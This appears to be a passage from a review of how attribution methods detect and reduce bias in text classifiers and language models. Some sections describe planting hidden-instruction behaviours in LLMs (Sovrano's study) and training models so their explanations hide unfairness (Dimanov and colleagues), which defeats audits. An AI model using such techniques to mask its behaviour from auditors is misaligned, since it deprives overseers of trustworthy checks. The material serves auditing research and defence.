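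Gender cues learned from one collection of texts may not hold in another. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict gender from blog posts and reached 79% accuracy on other posts from the same collection. On English online conversations, the same model was right only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on the conversations reached 69% on the blogs, so some of the cues did carry over. But even simple differences in style could reverse between languages, with women using more adjectives than men in the English conversations and fewer in the Spanish ones.

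## How well explanation weights identify biased predictions

Suppose an audit finds that "Muslim" has a large weight in many of an abuse detector's predictions. The auditor might draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the weight is faithful, meaning it matches what the model computes. The second is that the weight predicts unfair outcomes, meaning the comments in which "Muslim" has the largest weight are also the ones whose scores change most when another religion replaces it. The third is that the weight explains those outcomes, meaning the model's reliance on the word causes the unfairness. A weight can predict unfairness without explaining it, for example if both are larger when the model is unsure.

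### Sensitive token reliance

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues used two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, to test whether explanation weights predict unfair outcomes. They covered race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish), and for each category kept only comments that mention a single group. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to label the comments as toxic or non-toxic. They also tested three fairly small language models, Llama 3.2, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which answered "yes" or "no" to a question about toxicity.

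The researchers explained the predictions with 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. They then reduced each explanation to a single number, the sensitive token reliance. This is the attribution of whichever sensitive token has the largest weight in either direction:

$$r(x)=a_{j^*},\qquad j^*=\underset{j\in S(x)}{\arg\max}\;|a_j|$$

Here *S*(*x*) is the set of sensitive tokens in the text. If a comment contains two of them, with weights of +0.12 and −0.30, its reliance is −0.30. Adding up or averaging the weights gave similar results.

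Finally, Wang and colleagues correlated reliance with individual unfairness, the change in the model's probability when the comment names a different group. They computed the correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values to get what they call the fairness correlation. The table shows it for comments about race in Civil Comments.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
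|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute weights | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion, signed weights | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradients, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradients, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion worked best for BERT, and the L2 norm of the gradients worked best for Qwen3-4B. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness, and 0.32 for only about 10%, so the weights predict unfairness much less well for the prompted model. Because the measure averages absolute values, random weights would score around 0.03 rather than zero with four combinations of about 1,000 comments each. Kernel SHAP was therefore no better than chance for Qwen3-4B.

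That result probably doesn't show how well Shapley values work in general. Occlusion runs the model about once per word and took 0.33 seconds per comment on BERT, while Kernel SHAP took 0.14 seconds. Kernel SHAP therefore seems to have used fewer altered texts than the comments had words, which would make its estimates very noisy. Plain gradients were also much faster than occlusion on Qwen3-4B, taking 0.24 seconds per comment compared with 4.2.

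### Why the mean did worse than the L2 norm

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of means to the difficulty of getting each word's direction right. Individual unfairness also has no sign, so even correct signed weights can fail to correlate with it. This may also contribute, but it cannot be the main reason, because removing the signs from the occlusion weights only raised the correlation for BERT from 0.62 to 0.66. As an example of the effect, suppose the weights of "Muslim" in four comments are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the swaps change the scores by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The signed weights have a correlation of zero with the unfairness, while their absolute values match it perfectly.

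Occlusion and individual unfairness should usually agree, because both start from the original score and change the same word. Occlusion masks the word, and individual unfairness replaces it. This similarity makes the strong results for occlusion less surprising.

An auditor who has a list of sensitive words and their counterparts can run the swap test directly, without an explanation. For race, this takes one extra run of the model per comment. Explanations would be more useful for words without a counterpart, but the experiment did not test whether the weights of such words predict unfairness. It also did not test topic weights.

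The researchers tested an incomplete word list by calculating reliance from only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her"), while still measuring unfairness with 222 words per gender. The correlations hardly changed. This is reassuring for auditors whose lists have gaps, although pronouns are probably the most common gender words in the comments.

The general pattern also held on Jigsaw, on tweets labelled by sentiment, and in two language models without the usual training on human values. The correlations were lower in models trained on extra copies of the comments with the groups swapped. Those models had little individual unfairness left to detect.

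### Can people use the weights?

Wang and colleagues also showed six people explanations and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The test used 48 correct predictions, half from BERT and half from Qwen3-4B. The ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 for absolute occlusion weights and 0.40 for attention. For gradients multiplied by the input, the correlation was 0.12 using the L2 norm and −0.08 using the mean.

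The explanations that people found easiest to interpret were not the most helpful. People rated the L2 version of gradients multiplied by the input as the most interpretable, at 3.2 out of 5, and attention as the least, at 2.3. Showing the direction of the occlusion weights lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.34, and four of the six people said explanations without direction helped them more. But with only 48 examples, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.64, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

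### Language models as judges

An auditor could also ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B classify 4,000 comments about race and then asked it whether stereotypes or biases had influenced each answer. It answered yes for only 86 predictions, which were much less unfair on average than the rest, with an individual unfairness of 0.07 percentage points compared with 2.59.

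The researchers then asked Qwen3-4B for the five words that most influenced each answer, and counted a prediction as biased if the list included a sensitive word. This worked better. They repeated both tests with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, as the judge of Qwen3-4B's predictions. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest reliance, as measured by the L2 norm of the gradients.

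| Judge | Predictions flagged | Unfairness if flagged | Unfairness if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradients, L2 norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The half of the predictions that the gradients flagged contained about 98% of all the individual unfairness. GPT-OSS-120B's yes-or-no answers were informative, but the 399 predictions it flagged contained only about 17% of it. Both judges are far weaker than the best current models, so a newer judge might do better.

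The nearly perfect split for gradients may partly reflect the model's confidence. When the model is confident, the same change in log-odds moves the probability less, so swapping the group has a smaller effect. Gradients of the probability shrink for the same reason, for every word in the comment. If the attributions explain probabilities, undecided predictions will therefore have both larger weights and more individual unfairness, even if the model relies equally on the sensitive word in every prediction.

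Wang and colleagues found that raw weights worked better than normalised ones, which fits this explanation, since normalising removes differences in overall strength. Comparing only comments that the classifier labels with similar confidence would show how much of the correlation remains. An auditor who wants a list of predictions to review can use the weights whatever this comparison shows, but one who wants to say that reliance on the word "Black" caused the unfairness needs to make it.

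### Choosing the fairest model

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether weights can identify the fairest of several models. They compared seven versions of each encoder (BERT and RoBERTa), one ordinary and six trained with techniques meant to reduce bias, and four prompts for each prompted model, including one that told the model not to rely on stereotypes. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance, measured on a validation set of 500 comments (200 for religion), and checked this ranking against average individual unfairness on the test set.

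No explanation method consistently predicted the fairness ranking as well as the much simpler approach of measuring individual unfairness on the validation set. For the prompted models, the simpler approach ranked all four versions correctly. It was also best at identifying the fairest version, and it often takes less computation than generating an explanation.

Some explanation methods did well in particular cases, such as the L2 norm of the gradients for race and religion in BERT. These successes are weak evidence because some good results were likely to occur by chance. A random ranking of four versions has a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right, and the researchers tried 15 variants on each model for three kinds of bias.

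Group disparities were even harder to predict. Neither reliance nor the disparities on the validation set predicted the test-set ranking better than chance. This suggests that many of the differences in disparity between versions were noise, so an auditor who picks the version with the smallest disparity on a few hundred comments may gain nothing.

The invented figures below show how weights can identify a model's unfair predictions but fail to identify the fairer of two models.

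| | Reliance in three comments | Individual unfairness | Average reliance | Average unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Model B | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Within each model, the comment with the highest reliance also has the highest unfairness. But model B's average reliance is more than twice model A's, while its unfairness is half as large. The relationship between weight and outcome differs between the models, which can happen when models differ in confidence or combine words differently.

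Wang and colleagues suggest that the techniques for reducing bias changed this relationship. For the prompted models, the four versions are the same network with different instructions. The added instructions may change how the explanation distributes weight, even where the network treats the comment the same way. Developers can also train a model to produce explanations that look unbiased while its predictions remain biased.

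### Faithfulness is a separate question

One common way to measure faithfulness is to mask the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues did this for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. They then calculated two scores:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})\big],\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}\big[f(x)-f(x_{k})\big]$$

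Here *x*∖*k* is the text without its top *k* percent of tokens, and *x*_k is the text with only those tokens. Suppose a comment scores 0.80, and masking more and more of the top words lowers this to 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. The comprehensiveness is the average drop, 0.325. A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency, because the top words alone should nearly reproduce the original score. (This sufficiency is a property of an explanation, unlike the sufficiency of a single word that Balkır and colleagues measured.)

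The table compares comprehensiveness, in percentage points, with the fairness correlation for BERT. DecompX traces each word's contribution through the network's layers.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.1 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion, signed weights | 13.2 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.7 | 0.45 |
| Plain gradients, L2 norm | 4.8 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 4.5 | 0.62 |
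| Occlusion, absolute weights | 0.8 | 0.66 |

The method that best identified unfair predictions had almost the worst score on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between a method's faithfulness and its ability to detect bias, and they advise against using faithfulness to choose a method for bias detection. They give two reasons for the mismatch. The first is that faithfulness scores depend on every word in the text, while reliance depends only on the sensitive words. The second is that faithfulness tests mask words, while individual unfairness compares one group's name with another's.

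The two occlusion rows suggest a third reason, since they contain the same weights with and without signs. Absolute weights rank words that lower the score alongside words that raise it. Masking both kinds at once barely changes the score, so the explanation looks unfaithful. Some of the apparent conflict between faithfulness and bias detection therefore comes from scoring unsigned weights with a signed test.

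Across the 15 variants in the full results, comprehensiveness correlates with the fairness correlation at about 0.19 for BERT and 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. With so few variants, neither figure differs reliably from zero, but a moderate link remains possible.

An auditor who wants to flag suspicious predictions can test an explanation method directly by swapping identity terms in a sample of texts and checking whether the weights predict how the model's scores change. Faithfulness matters more when the auditor wants to explain why the model made a prediction. If the weight of "Muslim" does not reflect what the model computes, it cannot explain an unfair score, even if it helps predict such scores.

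### Explanations of text where only gender words matter

With real comments, nobody knows which words the model should rely on. *GECOBench* avoids this problem by using sentences that differ only in their gender words. The researchers took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. In one dataset, they changed every gender word, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In a harder one, they changed only the words that refer to the subject, so the same sentence became "He touches the heart of his Aunt".

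A model that predicts which version it is reading can learn nothing useful from words like "heart", because they occur equally often in all three. A good explanation should therefore put its weight on the altered words. The researchers measured this with mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls on them:

$$\text{MA}=\sum_{j}s_j h_j$$

The weights *s*ⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1, and *h*ⱼ is 1 for an altered word and 0 for any other. If two altered words have weights of 0.9 and 0, and an unaltered word has the remaining 0.1, the mass accuracy is 0.9. Missing one of the altered words does not in itself lower an explanation's score, because the model may need only one of them.

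The trained BERT models classified at least 98% of sentences correctly in the easier dataset and at least 90% in the harder one. Yet most attribution methods put less than a quarter of their weight on the altered words in the harder dataset. They often did better in the easier one, which has more altered words. Integrated gradients had the highest mass accuracy for BERT, and LIME and a variant of SHAP also did comparatively well. None of them matched a baseline that ignores the model and measures how strongly each word is associated with the label.

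Some of the misplaced weight seems to come from BERT itself. When the researchers retrained or fine-tuned its embeddings but left its attention layers unchanged, explanations of the easier dataset improved, although accuracy was already close to 100%. They conclude that the embeddings contain gender associations from BERT's original training texts. A small one-layer model not trained on those texts also had much better explanations, but that comparison is less informative because a one-layer model may be easier to explain regardless of its training data.

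Mass accuracy is not the same as faithfulness. In the harder dataset, "Aunt" is equally common in all three versions of a sentence, so the benchmark treats it as irrelevant, but a model might still use it. If "Aunt" makes the whole sentence look more female, the model could subtract this effect to judge the subject's gender more accurately. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. A faithful explanation would give "Aunt" a weight, and the benchmark would count that weight as a mistake.

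A word can therefore have a real weight even though it has no association with the label in the data. An auditor who finds a weight on "kitchen" in a gender classifier should check whether "kitchen" predicts gender by itself before describing the weight as a learned association.

The attribution method can also systematically favour particular words or punctuation marks regardless of the task, which *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) calls lexical bias. The paper also examines preferences for positions in the text. It compares how often plain and integrated gradients rank commas, full stops and each of the first 20 positions highest when explaining the same kind of classifier. A preference for certain positions could distort topic weights if, for example, people tend to mention their families at the beginning of a text.

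### Planted behaviours in language models

Another way to test explanations against a known answer is to plant a behaviour in a model and check whether the explanations reveal it. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) did this with three GPT models and two Llama models. The behaviours came from hidden instructions, which required no retraining and applied only to certain topics. For example, a model had to answer in a single sentence unless the topic was very common.

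The explanations were based on topic ratings instead of words. Each model rated thousands of topics about climate, health and gender equality on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or controversial they were. Software then measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of the model's answers, and a language model judged how misleading they were. The 14 planted triggers ranged from a condition on one property to combinations of conditions on several. The hardest applied to topics with an interdisciplinarity rating of 1, 3 or 5 but not 2 or 4.

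SHAP can rank the 11 properties but cannot produce a rule. Its top-ranked property was part of the planted trigger in only 42% of cases for the GPT models and 33% for the Llama models, though this is better than guessing.

Sovrano compared this with RuleFit, which extracts rules such as "if the topic is uncommon and positive, the answer is longer" from decision trees. RuleFit ranked the exact planted rule first in 31% of cases. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP values to select the properties that go into the rules, and it ranked the planted rule first in 57% of cases. The table shows how often the planted rule ranked first for each type of trigger, averaged over the five models.

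| Trigger | SHAP (property) | RuleFit (exact rule) | RuleSHAP (exact rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Two properties together | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Separate ranges of a property | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The columns for SHAP and the rule methods are not directly comparable, because naming one relevant property is easier than finding a whole rule. RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit nearly disappears when rules are scored by how well they cover the right topics, whatever their wording. The top rules' median scores for this overlap were 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, where 1 is perfect.

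Even RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. In a real audit, the auditor would not know what to look for and would have to decide which of the highly ranked rules describe real behaviour.

Some of the explanations may have failed because the planted behaviour was weak. The instruction about answer length had a strong effect on GPT-4o mini, with a correlation of 0.87 between how common the topic was and how long the answer was, on a measure that also captures nonlinear relationships. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was only 0.15. The study also planted general habits of style rather than reactions to social groups, so it shows that global explanations can miss behaviour that is certainly present, but it gives no miss rate for social bias.

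### When explanations are less accurate for one gender

Comparing topic weights between groups assumes that the explanations work equally well for both. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for texts about men and women. They applied six attribution methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and scored the explanations on seven measures. Four measured faithfulness, two measured how few words carried most of the weight, and one measured how much the explanation changed after a tiny change to the input.

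The texts included the female and male sentences from *GECOBench* and 1,675 pairs of sentences that a language model had written about gender stereotypes. The researchers also turned American criminal records into short texts, from which the models predicted whether a person would reoffend.

The quality of the explanations differed significantly between the genders in 3,647 (72.4%) of the 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method, measure and training run, compared with the 5% that chance would produce. In 54.8% of all combinations, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. Across the six explanation methods, the share of combinations with a significant difference this large ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for integrated gradients multiplied by the input.

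Neither gender consistently had worse explanations; which one did depended on the model and the measure. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is conventionally considered small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random explanation for the gender with better explanations would score higher than a random one for the other gender about 56% of the time. The 5,040 combinations are also not independent findings, because they reuse the same models and sentences.

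Significant differences were most frequent on the sentences from *GECOBench*, where gender was the label. More than 95% of runs on these sentences had a significant difference in two faithfulness measures that fade words out gradually instead of removing them, compared with less than 40% of runs for criminal records and less than 20% for stereotypes.

Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the *GECOBench* sentences to exclude influence from earlier training texts. More than 80% of the runs still had significant differences. The researchers conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the problem.

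But a model can cause such a difference in faithfulness scores even when the explanations are perfect. Imagine a classifier that predicts "male" unless it finds a female word. For "She is late", masking "she" changes the prediction, so an explanation that highlights "she" gets a high comprehensiveness score. For "He is late", masking "he" changes nothing, so no explanation can score well. The explanations for men then seem flawed only because the model treats "male" as the default. Dhaini and colleagues report that different explanation methods usually favoured the same gender within a given model, and infer that the model influences the direction of the difference more than the method does.

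Either way, the difference could mislead an auditor. If the classifier with a default answer gives "mother" a large weight and "father" almost none, an auditor could conclude that it associates only women with family. Explaining the predictions for both the original texts and copies with the genders swapped would help to separate the content of the texts from how the model and the explanation method handle each gender.

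### Reasoning models

Wang and colleagues left out models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When they tried such models, the attributions fell mainly on the reasoning instead of the comment. This makes sense because the final "yes" or "no" follows directly from the preceding text. If the model has written that a comment insults Muslims, that sentence will get most of the weight, and "Muslim" in the comment may get very little even if it led the model to write the sentence.

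A low weight on the sensitive word is therefore not evidence that a reasoning model is fair. The findings about occlusion and L2 norms come from models that answer immediately, and there is no good reason to assume they apply to reasoning models.

Swap tests still work because they only require the final answers. The auditor changes the group in the comment, lets the model reason again from the beginning and compares the results. Occlusion can work the same way if the model writes new reasoning after each change. If the model's reasoning varies from run to run, the auditor has to run each version several times to distinguish the effect of the word from random variation. Occlusion then takes many runs for a long comment, because each word needs its own version.

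## Turning audit findings into fairness constraints

An audit can show that an abuse filter gives family words a large weight, but the developers still have to decide whether that weight is acceptable. If it isn't, they can change the training data, drop words, penalise attributions during training or constrain the model's error rates. These remedies act on different quantities, so a model can improve on one measure of fairness while getting worse on another.

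### Which associations to forbid

Suppose an audit finds that an abuse filter raises its score for words about family, violence and sex. Whether each of these associations is a fault depends on what the filter is for.

Violent words are direct evidence if the filter has to catch threats. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained models on posts from the social network Gab, which were labeled as hate if they degraded people or called for violence. A model that gave "kill" no weight would miss some of the hateful posts. On a forum about war news, weighting "kill" as heavily as on Gab would cause many false alarms, so the developers might want to reduce the weight, though probably not to zero.

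Family words are weaker evidence of abuse. Some insults mention the reader's mother, but most comments about mothers are harmless, and family words can be a proxy for women. Forbidding their association with abuse is reasonable if the filter can recognise the insults from the rest of the sentence. Whether to forbid the association for sexual words depends on the site's rules. A children's site may ban sexual content whether or not it is abusive, but the same filter would remove questions about contraception from a health forum.

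The answers change again for a model that screens job applications. An employer should not reject people for having children, so words about family should have no influence on the model's output. Words such as "combat" may be a proxy for being male, but they also describe relevant experience for a security job.

Alves, Amblard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* that a hate speech detector should respond to offensive words but not to the variety of English a person writes. A slur that members of a group have reclaimed can be an offensive word or part of their variety of English, so even a list of slurs leaves room for disagreement. Developers can at least write down which topics are relevant under the label's definition before they see the weights, which makes it harder to justify whatever the model happens to have learned.

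### Changing the training data

Developers can rebalance the training data so that each group appears equally often or has a similar mix of labels. They can also add a copy of each text with the group words swapped. If "Muslims are welcome here" is labeled harmless, the copy "Christians are welcome here" gets the same label. The group's name then no longer helps to predict the label.

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on BERT models that detect toxic comments. The table shows the results for comments about Black and white people, with disparities and individual unfairness in percentage points.

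| Training data | Accuracy | False positive disparity | False negative disparity | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.4% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Groups balanced | 79.3% | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Groups and labels balanced | 78.0% | 2.4 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Swapped copies added | 76.8% | 5.9 | 18.5 | 0.5 |

Swapping made the model much less sensitive to the group's name but nearly doubled the gap in missed abuse. This can happen because people write about the groups differently. If abuse of one group is harder to recognise from its wording, a weight on the group's name may have helped the model catch it. Removing that weight then leaves more of the abuse undetected.

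The two kinds of measure can disagree about which group is worse off. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, found that the share of toxic comments an ordinary BERT model caught was 2.8 percentage points lower for comments about women than for comments about men. Yet rewriting the same toxic comments to be about women instead of men raised the share it caught by 2.3 points. Adding swapped copies to the training data cut the effect of rewriting to 0.4 points but left the gap between the groups almost unchanged, at 2.6. Repeating comments from under-represented groups reversed that gap, to 2.2 points in favor of comments about women, and raised the effect of rewriting to 5.2 points.

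Combining the two approaches worked better. When Chen and colleagues removed comments from over-represented groups and added swapped copies, the effect of rewriting fell to 0.1 points and the gap between real comments fell to 1.7 points. The improvement in the gap is uncertain because its standard deviation across five training runs was 1.9 points.

### Dropping words and averaging the models

FixOut, which Alves and colleagues adapted from tables to text, combines models that leave out different sensitive words. The user supplies a list of these words. FixOut explains the original model with LIME or SHAP, ranks the words by their overall contribution and checks whether any sensitive words are near the top. For each one that is, it trains a new model without that word. It also trains one model without any of them, then averages the new models' probabilities to make the final prediction.

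With *n* sensitive words, there are *n* + 1 models, and each word is missing from two of them. With three words, that is half of the models, but with seven it is a quarter. Alves and colleagues therefore drop words in groups. They put "black" and "white" in one group and variants of a racial slur in two others, so there are four models, and each word is missing from half of them.

They tested this on a balanced set of about 8,300 offensive and harmless tweets. The contribution of every selected word, as measured by LIME, fell, often by nearly half. A drop of about this size is expected, because Mardaoui and Garreau proved that averaging models also averages their LIME weights. If two of the four models cannot use a word and the other two treat it as before, its weight falls by half.

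For text, Alves and colleagues measured only how much the chosen words contributed to the classifier's decisions and did not compare error rates between groups. The experiment therefore shows that FixOut reduces reliance on those words, but not that it makes decisions fairer. Most of the words were slurs, so the method may also have reduced the classifier's use of legitimate evidence of abuse.

### Adding an attribution penalty

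An attribution penalty discourages the model from relying on chosen words while it learns. Training normally makes a number called the loss as small as possible, and the penalty adds a second term to it:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

*L*_task measures how badly the model predicts the labels. *L*_debias measures how much weight the model gives to the sensitive tokens, so the software has to compute attributions at every training step. The number α sets how much accuracy the developers will give up to reduce that weight.

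Suppose model A has a task loss of 0.30 and a debias loss of 0.20, while model B has 0.33 and 0.05. With α = 0.1, the totals are 0.32 and 0.335, so training favours A. With α = 1, they are 0.50 and 0.38, so it favours B. The two models tie at α = 0.2. If α is zero, the debias loss has no effect on training. If α is extremely large, the model will avoid using the sensitive words even if its predictions become much worse.

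Liu and Avci (2019) described an early version in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They trained a small neural network on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages and penalised the squared integrated gradients of identity words. The toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. Accuracy on ordinary comments rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%. Training took 30 minutes instead of one, or six minutes with a rougher approximation of the integral.

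Liu and Avci also tested artificial sentences such as "Being [identity] is wonderful". The false positive disparity across identity words fell from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder reduced it to zero, because the sentences differed only in those words. Any model that ignores identity words will pass this test, even if it relies on proxies. On real comments containing identity words, the improvement was much smaller. Wrongly flagged comments fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of the total, and missed abusive comments rose from 5.7% to 5.8%.

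They acknowledge that their model also ignores identity words when people use them as insults. Kennedy and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by penalising a word's average effect across different contexts. Their method replaces nearby words with alternatives from a language model, masks the identity word in each version and averages the change in the score:

$$\phi(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x)-s(x_{\setminus w})\big],\qquad L_{\text{debias}}=\sum_{w}\phi(w)^2$$

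Here *s* is the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and the average is over the sampled contexts. Suppose one in five sampled contexts is hostile, and "Muslims" raises *s* by 0.20 next to hostile words and lowers it by 0.05 next to harmless ones. The average effect is zero, so the penalty still allows the model to use the word in context.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts and penalised 25 identity words. They counted false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these words, assuming that none of the articles were hateful. The table shows averages over ten training runs. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged.

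| Model | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9% | 66.8% | 22.2% |
| Identity words deleted | 67.6% | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64.3% | 69.4% | 9.9% |

The stronger penalty reduced false alarms about as much as deleting the words did, without the loss of recall that deletion caused. However, it lowered precision on Gab, where more of the posts the classifier flagged were harmless. The weaker penalty caused no loss on Gab but improved results on news articles less.

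The penalty also changed which other words mattered. "Poisoned", "blamed" and "punished" rose in the ranking, which may mean the model learned more about hostile language. But "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also entered the top 20, so some of the new words were no more relevant than the old ones.

### Results by fairness measure

In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues tested penalties based on several attribution methods. They trained their toxicity detectors to reduce the average sensitive token reliance in each comment. They left out Kernel SHAP and two other methods because the gradients needed for training are hard to compute for those methods. For occlusion, they masked all of a comment's sensitive words at once instead of one at a time.

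They chose α using a validation set, separately for each fairness measure. For most methods, they tried values from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus the unfairness.

The most consistent improvement was in the false negative rate, the share of abusive comments missed, where the gap between groups shrank for race, gender and religion. Accuracy disparities also fell for gender, individual unfairness fell for race, and all three group disparities fell for religion. Penalties based on attention and on the L2 norm of gradients multiplied by the input gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy overall.

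Not every measure improved for race when the penalty was applied to integrated gradients. The figures are in percentage points, and each row describes the penalised models chosen for that row's measure. The ordinary model's accuracy was 78.97%.

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Penalised BERT | Accuracy after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy disparity | 1.63 | 3.34 | 78.55% |
| False positive disparity | 1.04 | 3.34 | 78.55% |
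| False negative disparity | 8.85 | 2.14 | 77.98% |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 78.37% |

The large gap in false negatives shrank by about three quarters, while the two small gaps grew. The published figures for the penalised models are identical in the first two rows. This is unlikely for two different measures, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

The penalty also seems to work with an incomplete word list. Wang and colleagues got similar results for gender when they penalised only five pronouns instead of the full vocabulary.

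Combining a penalty with changes to the data reduced individual unfairness even more. For race, it was 0.55 points with swapped copies alone, 1.47 with a penalty on gradients multiplied by the input, and 0.001 with both. The study doesn't report the accuracy of the combined models, which is necessary to interpret this result because a model that gives every comment the same score would also have no individual unfairness.

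### Why an earlier experiment found no improvement

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, used a similar penalty to show how developers could hide unfairness. They worked with tables of personal data, such as census and credit records, instead of text. They took trained neural networks and retrained them with a penalty on the gradient for one sensitive feature, such as gender or age:

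$$L'=L+\frac{\alpha}{n}\left\lVert\nabla_{X_{:,j}}L\right\rVert_p$$

Here *X*:,ⱼ is the table column containing the sensitive feature, and *n* is the number of people. They used *p* = 1, which adds up the absolute gradients.

The penalty made the feature appear unimportant under six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. In one census dataset, SHAP ranked gender among the top five features for about 3,800 people on average before retraining and for almost nobody afterward. But the penalty had no consistent effect on six fairness measures, and some models became less fair.

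Wang and colleagues attribute the different results to how the two studies chose α. Dimanov and colleagues chose α = 3 because it gave the sensitive feature a low attribution while keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. If nearly all the predictions stay the same, the groups' error rates must also stay nearly the same. Choosing α this way therefore limited how much fairness could improve, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for the α that improved it most.

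This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested the effect of how α is chosen on its own, and the studies also used different data, models and penalties. Repeating the experiment on the census data with α chosen for fairness would show how much that choice matters. For text, a useful control would penalise randomly chosen words and select α in the same way. If fairness improved just as much, the improvement could not be attributed to penalising sensitive words in particular.

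### Auditing a model after the penalty

A low weight on "Muslim" is weak evidence of fairness if developers trained the model to give that word a low weight. Wang and colleagues therefore retested whether reliance on race words predicted individual unfairness, this time in BERT models they had penalised for that reliance.

Occlusion still worked after training with explanation-based penalties, as did the L2 norms of plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and the related method DeepLift. Attention became much less informative, particularly if the penalty had also used attention. Integrated gradients became less reliable after training with gradient-based penalties. An auditor who knows which explanation method the penalty used should therefore use a different one, preferably occlusion.

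These results are compatible with the low weights that Dimanov and colleagues found. For example, if a penalty reduces the reliance in three comments from 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, an auditor who flags weights above 0.05 will find nothing. But the third comment still has the highest weight, so ranking the comments can still identify the most biased prediction. Auditors of penalised models should compare comments within the model instead of using a fixed threshold.

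### Why zero weight does not guarantee equal outcomes

A model can ignore group membership and still make all its mistakes on one group. Dimanov and colleagues give an example with five people, one young and four older, in which the model's only input is a number other than age. It judges all four older people correctly but rejects the young person, who deserved a good outcome. Among those who deserved a good outcome, the model therefore accepts every older person and no young person.

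Words that act as proxies for gender can systematically give a text classifier different true positive rates for men and women. Suppose a classifier recognises surgeons by the word "trauma", which occurs in 80% of male surgeons' biographies and 60% of female surgeons'. It will correctly identify 80% of the men and 60% of the women. A test that swaps "she" and "he" will find no bias, because the swap doesn't change any prediction.

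Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on the web biographies in Bias in Bios. They trained a logistic regression model to predict each person's occupation from the words in the biography. They then multiplied the weights of all words on a list of explicit gender terms by the same number, which let them control how strongly the model used those words. For each occupation *y*, they measured the gap in the true positive rate, the share of people in that occupation whom the model identified correctly:

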